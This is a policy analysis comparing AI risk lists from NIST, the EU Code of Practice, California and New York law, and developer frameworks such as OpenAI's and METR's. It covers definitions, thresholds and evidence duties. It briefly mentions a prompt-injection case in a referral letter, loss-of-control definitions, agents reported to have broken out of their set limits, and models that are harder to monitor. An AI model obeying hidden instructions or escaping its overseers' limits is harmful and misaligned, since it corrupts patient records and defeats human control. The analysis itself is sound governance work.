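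Suppose a hospital wants a tool that summarizes a patient's records on one page for the doctor. A small company sells the tool, which runs on another developer's large model. The table compares the risks a reviewer could find using NIST's twelve categories with those they could find using only OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

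| NIST category | What the reviewer might find | Found with the frontier framework alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | The summary invents a test result | No |
| Data Privacy | The seller keeps patient records and trains on them | No |
| Environmental Impacts | The tool uses a very large model for a job that a smaller one could do | No |
| Harmful Bias or Homogenization | Summaries are worse when the notes quote patients who speak another language | No |
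| Human-AI Configuration | Doctors stop checking the original records | No |
| Information Integrity | "Possible stroke" in the notes becomes "stroke" in the summary | No |
| Information Security | Hidden instructions in a referral letter change the summary | No, only the model's ability to attack other systems |
| Intellectual Property | The tool copies a copyrighted assessment form into its summaries | No |
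| Value Chain and Component Integration | The seller switches to a different model without telling the hospital | No |
| CBRN Information or Capabilities | The underlying model could help someone make a weapon | Yes, for biological and chemical weapons |

The two remaining categories, on dangerous and obscene content, would probably add little for this tool, with one exception. A filter meant to block talk of self-harm might remove a suicide attempt from a summary, which could be disastrous. NIST notes that the limitations of these systems can be dangerous in some settings, but its definition is about producing harmful content, so a reviewer who read only the definition could miss this problem.

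The frontier framework covers the weapons risk, but the hospital can do almost nothing about it, and refusing to buy the tool wouldn't make the model less dangerous. The same is true of the model's ability to attack networks, which an attacker could use against the hospital whether or not the hospital was a customer. The framework could still help the hospital choose between two suppliers, because it shows how carefully a developer tests its models and protects them from theft.

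Some of these harms also affect each other, so the reviewer can't assess them separately. Suppose the tool writes 2,000 summaries a week, and ten have a serious error. If doctors catch eight of those, two go unnoticed. The seller then releases a version that makes half as many errors, but doctors trust it more and catch only half of them. Now an average of 2.5 bad summaries go unnoticed each week. A reviewer who measured only Confabulation would have approved the update, even though it left patients slightly worse off.

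The reviewer can start with three of NIST's suggested actions. The first (GV-6.1-009) is to check AI suppliers for privacy, security, intellectual property and other risks, and to look the suppliers up in databases of past incidents. The second (GV-1.6-003) is to record which underlying model and version each system uses. The last (GV-6.2-001) is to identify fallbacks in case something from a third party fails.

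A hospital in the EU should also use its contract to require the company selling the tool to pass on any documentation that matters for patient safety. Under the Code's Transparency chapter, the seller is the downstream provider, so it can request information from the model's developer. The hospital can't rely on the Code to get that information itself.

### The argument over breadth

The long list would serve the hospital better. Most of the harms likely there are common and fairly small, and none would come close to the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A short list of catastrophes would omit these harms, so the reviewer would have to think of them all without help.

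NIST's twelve categories appear to have equal standing, so a team with 24 working days might spend two on each, giving nerve agents and carbon emissions the same attention. The hospital would mostly waste its two days on nerve agents, while a company training one of the world's most capable models would need far more than two.

NIST says organisations may wish to allocate resources according to how severe and likely the harms are, and one of its suggested actions (GV-1.3-005) is to maintain a hierarchy of risks. But NIST doesn't provide a hierarchy, and it discusses bias at greater length than CBRN weapons. Readers could easily take the difference in length as a sign of which risks matter most.

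A forum comment on the 2024 draft profile, in *NIST seeks comments on draft AI guidance documents*, complained that NIST was far too relaxed about CBRN risks. The commenter objected that NIST cited reassuring RAND research without mentioning that it applied only to models accessed through an online interface, not to models people could download and modify. This is a fair criticism of how NIST used the evidence, but it is weaker as an argument against long lists, because a document about CBRN alone could have contained the same mistake.

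The EU had a similar dispute over which risks count as systemic. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the European commissioner for technology, argued that the provider of a model that qualifies as posing systemic risk must assess any systemic risks to health, safety, fundamental rights or society, without narrowing them further by severity. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter favoured limiting systemic risks to those from frontier capabilities.

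The letter's reading would protect people from more kinds of harm, and a provider couldn't dismiss a risk to fundamental rights just because it wouldn't cause deaths. But dropping the severity test wouldn't bring in harms that fail the law's other conditions, probably including discrimination by an ordinary recruitment model. The chairs' reading also seems more practical, since each extra systemic risk requires a full assessment.

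Breadth is therefore useful in a list for deployers but a drawback in one that triggers expensive duties. NIST wrote one list for both audiences. Removing categories would make the list less useful to the hospital, but ranking them for different kinds of organisation would help almost everyone. Until NIST does that, a deployer should go through all twelve quickly, drop those that barely apply and spend most of its time on the few that could seriously hurt someone.

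### The instruction to revise NIST's framework

Three of the twelve categories could become politically difficult for NIST to keep. In July 2025 the White House issued an instruction, which NIST (2026) quotes in a March presentation, to remove all mention of misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the general framework. If NIST applied the instruction to the profile too, the effect would depend on whether it removed only those words or also stopped covering the subjects.

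| NIST category | If NIST removed only the words | If NIST removed the subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Information Integrity | The definition would no longer mention misinformation but would keep disinformation | Much of the category would go |
| Harmful Bias or Homogenization | Very little would change, since "diversity" in this discussion means variety in a model's output | Examples about women and minorities would go, and perhaps the bias half of the category |
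| Environmental Impacts | Nothing would change, since the discussion mentions carbon emissions but not climate change | Most or all of the category would go |

The first row depends on NIST's own distinction between "misinformation", false content that people may spread by accident, and "disinformation", which is deliberate deception. Removing only misinformation would leave faked election content in the profile and take out honest mistakes, although Confabulation would still cover many of those.

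The revision could also affect the profile indirectly. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) lists "fair with harmful bias managed" as a characteristic of trustworthy AI. NIST links six of the profile's twelve risks, including Confabulation and Intellectual Property, to this characteristic. The instruction doesn't mention bias, so NIST could keep the characteristic. If NIST removed it, half of the profile's categories would refer to a characteristic that was no longer in the framework.

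The White House presented the change as a way to protect free speech. This argument is strongest for misinformation, because official guidance against false content raises the question of who decides what is false. It is much weaker for the environment, since a company can measure its electricity use without taking a position on climate policy. The main objection to the instruction is that the harms will continue whatever NIST calls them. For example, a tool that writes worse summaries for some patients is faulty, and a hospital needs to know about the fault even if it has no interest in diversity programmes.

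Some related work is continuing under other names. The same White House plan asked NIST to consider turning its deepfake evaluation programme into a formal guideline with a voluntary benchmark. As of March 2026, NIST planned to release the first tools and data for this in September. The programme covers part of the Information Integrity category, but it is for forensic examiners, so it wouldn't replace the profile's advice to companies.

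More than sixteen months after the instruction, NIST has not published the revised framework. In its March presentation, it listed the revision as future work, and on its framework page it says only that version 1.0 "is being revised". That page lists the July 2024 profile and an April 2026 concept note on critical infrastructure, but no version 2.0. A crosswalk should therefore still cite version 1.0 and the original twelve categories.

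If NIST deleted all three categories from the profile, a simple coverage score might not change. The EU Code's four specified risks currently match 4 of NIST's 12 categories and would match 3 of the remaining 9, which is 33% in both cases. EU law would still apply to the harms in those categories, so a US company selling its models in Europe would still have to deal with them, with less help from NIST.

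## Whether the lists are converging

NIST has not changed its twelve categories since July 2024, while the EU, several US states and most large developers have written or revised their own lists. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the think tank CSIS of nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks up to June 2026, describes growing agreement on how to govern frontier models but much less on which risks to govern. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish it in some form, and assess and reduce their models' risks. But two companies could do all of this and still test for entirely different risks.

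Whether the risk lists themselves are converging depends on how much agreement the word requires. The tests below run from weak to strong.

| Test | What it takes to pass | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Same headings | The lists name the same risks | Passed for CBRN, cyberattacks and loss of control, though NIST has no category for the last |
| Same definitions | The same cases fall under each heading | Partly passed, mostly where one body copied another |
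| Same thresholds and evidence | The same model triggers the same duties, on the same proof | Failed |
| Substitution | An authority accepts one document in place of another | Failed, with narrow exceptions |

### The same headings

The clearest movement has been in US state law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". Both laws now cover four kinds of event:

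- a model gives expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon
- a model carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight
- a model, again without oversight, does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- a model evades the control of its developer or user

The event must also be large. In California a single incident has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

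New York started with a different list. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 used the term "critical harm" and set the minimum at 100 deaths or serious injuries. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the governor reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's. The compromise replaced much of the bill's text. CSIS notes that the final amendments lowered the minimum to 50 and added loss of control. The governor signed them in March 2026.

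Both laws still appear to stand. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, described California as working out how to implement its law. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and Illinois enacted a similar one in mid-2026. The main threat to all three is federal preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June on a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years, but Congress does not appear to have passed it.

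The state laws cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which are three of the EU Code's four specified risks, but leave out the fourth, harmful manipulation. The 2026 Safety Report includes the same three, and most large developers' frameworks include at least two of them. NIST's profile has categories for weapons and cyberattacks but not for loss of control. In October 2026, NIST and two security agencies published a definition of "control incident", which brings US federal guidance somewhat closer to the other lists.

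As the other lists have converged on these headings, they have mostly moved further from NIST's. The EU dropped discrimination from its specified risks, and the Safety Report dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Both changes made the frontier lists more alike and removed subjects they had shared with NIST's profile.

### Who signed the EU Code

Signing the Code's safety chapter commits a developer to all four EU headings. The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of the Code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

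A company can sign without changing its main safety policy. OpenAI and Anthropic kept manipulation out of their main policies and dealt with it in separate documents written to comply with the law. OpenAI (2026) described its older Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" for managing the most serious risks when it published its Frontier Governance Framework in May. The new framework applies the relevant parts of that approach to specific legal duties.

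OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) on 31 July, two days before the EU could begin enforcing its rules on general-purpose models. OpenAI presents its two frameworks as a single system in which the governance framework "builds on" the older Preparedness Framework. That is true for cybersecurity, the only one of the four specified risks that the statement discusses in any detail. It is harder to accept for manipulation, because the Preparedness Framework has no manipulation category.

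The statement also describes work on Information Integrity, a risk that NIST lists and frontier frameworks mostly omit. OpenAI has endorsed a second EU code, on the transparency of AI-generated content. The company attaches information about origin to the images its models produce, adds a watermark that can survive if that information is lost, and is extending this approach to audio. NIST suggests measures of this kind for the same risk. A crosswalk limited to the safety chapter would miss this agreement between NIST and the EU.

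Broader evidence suggests that companies' procedures were already close to the Code's. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the Code's third draft with what leading developers had already committed to or were doing. CSIS interprets the results as showing a great deal of alignment. But the comparison covers safety and security measures, so it can't show whether the companies mean the same thing by each risk.

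### The same definitions

The state laws' headings look much like the EU's, but the state definitions are narrower. The verdicts below apply to the state entries and don't account for the minimum number of casualties, which would make every state entry narrower still.

| State entry | Closest EU risk | Verdict | A case that only one of them covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon | CBRN | Narrower | A well-meaning laboratory follows a model's advice and releases a pathogen (EU only) |
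| Cyberattack without human oversight | Cyber offence | Narrower, roughly | Human hackers use a model to black out a region but direct every step (EU only) |
| Evading the control of developer or user | Loss of control | Narrower | A developer can no longer modify a model reliably, although the model isn't evading anyone (EU only) |
| Serious crime without human oversight | Loss of control | Partial overlap | A thief sets an agent to steal and leaves it unsupervised, and it does as told (states only) |
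| None | Harmful manipulation | No match | A campaign uses a model to mislead millions of voters (EU only) |

The difference on cyberattacks matters most in practice. The EU Code covers expert attackers who use a very capable model, while the cyberattack entry in the state laws covers only attacks carried out with little human involvement. The expert attackers may be the more immediate danger. A developer that tested only for fully autonomous attacks could meet the state definition and still know too little for its EU assessment.

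California also narrowed its CBRN entry, moving it further from NIST's. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists an exemption for information that a model outputs in substantially the same form as a public source. NIST's category partly covers easier access to information, so a chatbot that saved someone a week of searching textbooks could fit NIST's definition while its answers fell under California's exemption.

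Developers have produced closer matches by copying official wording. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses "systemic risk" to cover both the EU's systemic risks and California's catastrophic risks. Its CBRN entry follows the EU's wording almost exactly, including its coverage of accidents. Its loss-of-control entry combines the EU's test of whether people can reliably direct, modify or shut down a model with California's list of crimes.

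The copying is less exact for manipulation. OpenAI's entry mentions influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, but not the "high-stakes decision-makers" in the EU's definition, so it may not cover a chatbot that persuades one minister in private. However, the entry introduces its examples with "including", so OpenAI could argue that it covers this case too.

Even the word "risk" has several meanings. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards for risk management. ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The standard for medical devices defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity, which is close to NIST's definition. OpenAI measures "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to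 some baseline. Most of the other frameworks don't define risk, although some appear to assume marginal risk.

The same model can rate differently under these definitions. If a dangerous recipe is already easy to find online, a chatbot that repeats it adds little marginal risk, but the probability and severity of an attack may still be high. A crosswalk that matches OpenAI's biological category to a hospital's risk register should record which kind of risk each measures.

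Meta and OpenAI choose which risks to include in almost the same way, even though they are competitors and Meta refused to sign the EU Code. Meta's framework requires a risk to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI's rule replaces "catastrophic" with "severe" and adds that the risk must be measurable.

### The same thresholds and evidence

Ziosi and colleagues found that companies set different thresholds for the same risk and rarely explained their choices. Some companies have one threshold per risk and others have two or more. It is also unclear whether thresholds at the same level of a single framework represent equal danger, so a company's top tier for biology may be much more or less dangerous than its top tier for cybersecurity.

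Older industries such as aviation set numerical limits that engineers can interpret consistently. Aviation regulators accept less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Most AI thresholds describe what a model could help someone do, without stating a likelihood. The difference is understandable, because aviation has decades of accident data and nobody knows the rate of AI-assisted biological attacks. But without a common measure, two AI thresholds can use the same key terms and still differ greatly in practice.

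Where the lists give numbers, the numbers differ. California's minimum is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. METR's template framework sets its threshold for chemical and biological weapons at more than 100 deaths, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework refers to thousands. For automated AI research, METR's threshold is a model that more than doubles the speed of researchers' work, while OpenAI's Critical threshold requires overall progress about five times as fast as in 2024. A model that tripled the pace on both measures would cross METR's threshold but not OpenAI's Critical one, though it might reach OpenAI's High threshold, which is lower.

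Frameworks may share a heading even when one of them has little worked out under it. OpenAI's governance framework has all four EU headings, but OpenAI treats its thresholds as reasonably settled for only two of them and part of a third. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets no tiers for it. It also calls its loss of control tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI improving itself.

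The laws also apply to different models. The EU's threshold is 10^25 computing operations of training, although the AI Office can designate smaller models. California and New York set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26, and reserve their main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. CSIS cites estimates from May 2026 that only three notable models had passed the higher threshold, while about fifteen fell between the two. A developer that trained a very capable model with relatively little compute could therefore have to complete a full risk assessment under EU law but have no duties under California's. In the text reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

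The lists also differ on who should supply the evidence. The EU Code requires outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the developer can't find suitable experts. Illinois also requires an outside evaluation. California dropped that requirement before its bill passed and only asks developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

Deadlines for reporting incidents also differ. Suppose a developer loses control of a model and one person dies. According to CSIS, the developer would have 10 days to report the death under the EU Code, 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California shortens its deadline to 24 hours if more people are in imminent danger.

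EU incident reporting is also much broader than the Code's list of specified risks. A "serious incident" includes violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property or the environment. Discrimination and environmental damage, which NIST lists and the four specified risks omit, can therefore still be reported to the AI Office if they are serious enough. But reporting happens after the harm, so it doesn't replace testing before release.

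METR's template offers one sign of movement towards common evidence. It presumes that a model has reached the biological threshold if it scores about as well on standard tests as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The developers of those models had all taken precautions because they couldn't rule out serious uplift. If other companies adopted this rule, they would apply it to roughly the same models, but their shared benchmark would be based on uncertainty about uplift. METR allows better evidence, such as a laboratory study, to overturn the presumption.

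### One document in place of another

The work a company does for one list rarely counts for another. For example, auditors can certify a company against the ISO/IEC 42001 standard, but the certificate only covers how the company manages AI. Dhiman warns that treating it as proof of compliance with the EU's AI Act is a mistake that could create legal liability.

Once the EU adopts "harmonised standards" under the Act, a company that meets one will be legally presumed to comply with the rules the standard covers. Following NIST's guidance creates no such presumption. Until a harmonised standard exists for general-purpose models, the Code serves a similar purpose for companies that sign it. The standards have been slow to arrive, which is one reason the EU agreed in May 2026 to postpone its rules for most high-risk systems to December 2027.

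Dhiman also points out that assessors using different documents can reach opposite conclusions about the same system without either being wrong. A credit-scoring tool is high-risk under EU law because lawmakers listed that use. An assessment using NIST's framework might find that the tool, with good safeguards, poses only a modest risk. He recommends recording both results instead of averaging them, which is sensible because the low score doesn't cancel the legal duty.

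NIST has published crosswalks between its general framework and other documents, including international standards. In January 2023 it compared the framework's characteristics of trustworthy AI with the EU's AI Act, which was then a proposal. These crosswalks help readers find related passages but don't make the documents legally equivalent. The 2023 comparison predates both the generative AI profile and the EU Code, and no official crosswalk appears to exist between the profile's twelve categories and the Code's systemic risks.

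California's law gives standards a modest role. According to CalMatters, it requires large developers to describe their approach to incorporating national and international standards into their frameworks. OpenAI states that its approach is "informed by" ISO 42001 and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, among other sources. It doesn't name the generative AI profile there, so the statement doesn't establish that OpenAI considered all twelve categories.

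The state laws come closest to letting one set of rules replace another. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that developers may follow instead of the state's own incident-reporting rules. A new state office in New York will have a similar power, according to Davis Polk. If both states designate the same federal procedure, a developer could follow it instead of two state ones. These powers cover only incident reporting, and they can be used only if a suitable federal standard exists.

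OpenAI's governance framework covers both California and the EU in one document, but it isn't another exception because neither authority has accepted the other's list. Each regulator can still decide that its own part is inadequate.

### Official pressure in the EU and the US

The EU's powers over providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and on 24 August the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. Those with systemic-risk models also got questions about their extra duties. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office now expects companies to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If he is right, companies that refuse to sign, such as Meta, will still have to address the EU's four headings.

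The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on recent safety incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. Such answers could eventually produce common evidence on loss of control, but only if regulators elsewhere can see them.

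The US federal government has preferred voluntary commitments. President Trump and a group of companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

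These commitments bring US practice closer to the EU's on outside scrutiny, and Meta is among the companies making them. But they concern how companies check themselves, so an auditor can confirm that a company follows its own controls without checking whether those controls cover manipulation or discrimination. The January standards could change this if they list specific risks.

A common international list looks unlikely for now. Uuk relays a *Financial Times* report that the EU has renewed its push for a global AI agreement but has so far failed to persuade Trump. European officials hope this will be easier now that Democrats have won both chambers of Congress, although the Commission's president said it would take time. The Trump administration has also opposed rules at home, setting up a task force through a December 2025 executive order to challenge state AI laws in court.

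Federal opposition may matter less to developers than it seems. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many of them to follow the strictest common standard among California, New York and Illinois wherever they operate. That would spread the three shared headings across the country without an act of Congress, but not the EU's fourth heading, manipulation, which none of the three states includes.

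### Where the agreement comes from

The lists are not quite the result of several independent groups studying the evidence and arriving at the same risks, so any agreement among them is a weaker reason to trust them.

President Biden's order of October 2023 named all three shared headings before most of the evidence for them existed. Trump revoked the order, but California's list still closely resembles it.

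The evidence has since become stronger, especially for cyberattacks. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Agents from several developers have also broken out of the limits set for them. These events help to justify the headings, but they can't explain why so many lists had already adopted them. Drafters chose risks mainly by how bad the worst case could be rather than by the strength of the evidence, since the lists leave out sexual deepfakes, which are much better documented than loss of control.

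Much of the recent convergence comes from law. New York's list came to match California's because the governor insisted on it. OpenAI and Anthropic cover manipulation in the documents they wrote for regulators but not in their main policies. Such agreement can disappear when the law changes. If the EU removed manipulation from the Code, neither company's main policy would require it to keep testing for manipulation.

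Several of the documents also share contributors. CSIS argues that the rules evolved together, through overlapping groups of academics, companies and civil society organisations, and that the EU did not simply export its model. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, chaired one of the EU Code's working groups and supported an earlier, stricter California bill. Rishi Bommasani was a vice-chair for the Code's transparency chapter and co-wrote the California policy report that preceded SB 53. Stephen Clare worked on both the 2026 Safety Report and *Trust but Verify*, the guide to implementing California's law. Marta Ziosi co-wrote that guide and led the Oxford comparison with international standards.

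Some overlap among the experts is to be expected, because few people understand frontier models well and governments would be foolish not to consult them. The experts may also agree because they are right. But their agreement across four documents is weaker confirmation than agreement among four separate groups would be, because a blind spot in one document is likely to recur in the others. CSIS notes that voices from the Global South are conspicuously absent from the process.

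Copying can make it harder to tell whether the lists are converging. METR based its template mainly on the EU Code and, to a lesser extent, on its own survey of developers' policies. If a developer adopted the template, its policy would have the EU's four headings, and the next survey would count one more policy with those headings even though nobody had reassessed the risks. Anyone who uses a crosswalk to argue that a risk is widely recognised should therefore check who drafted each list and which earlier documents they used.
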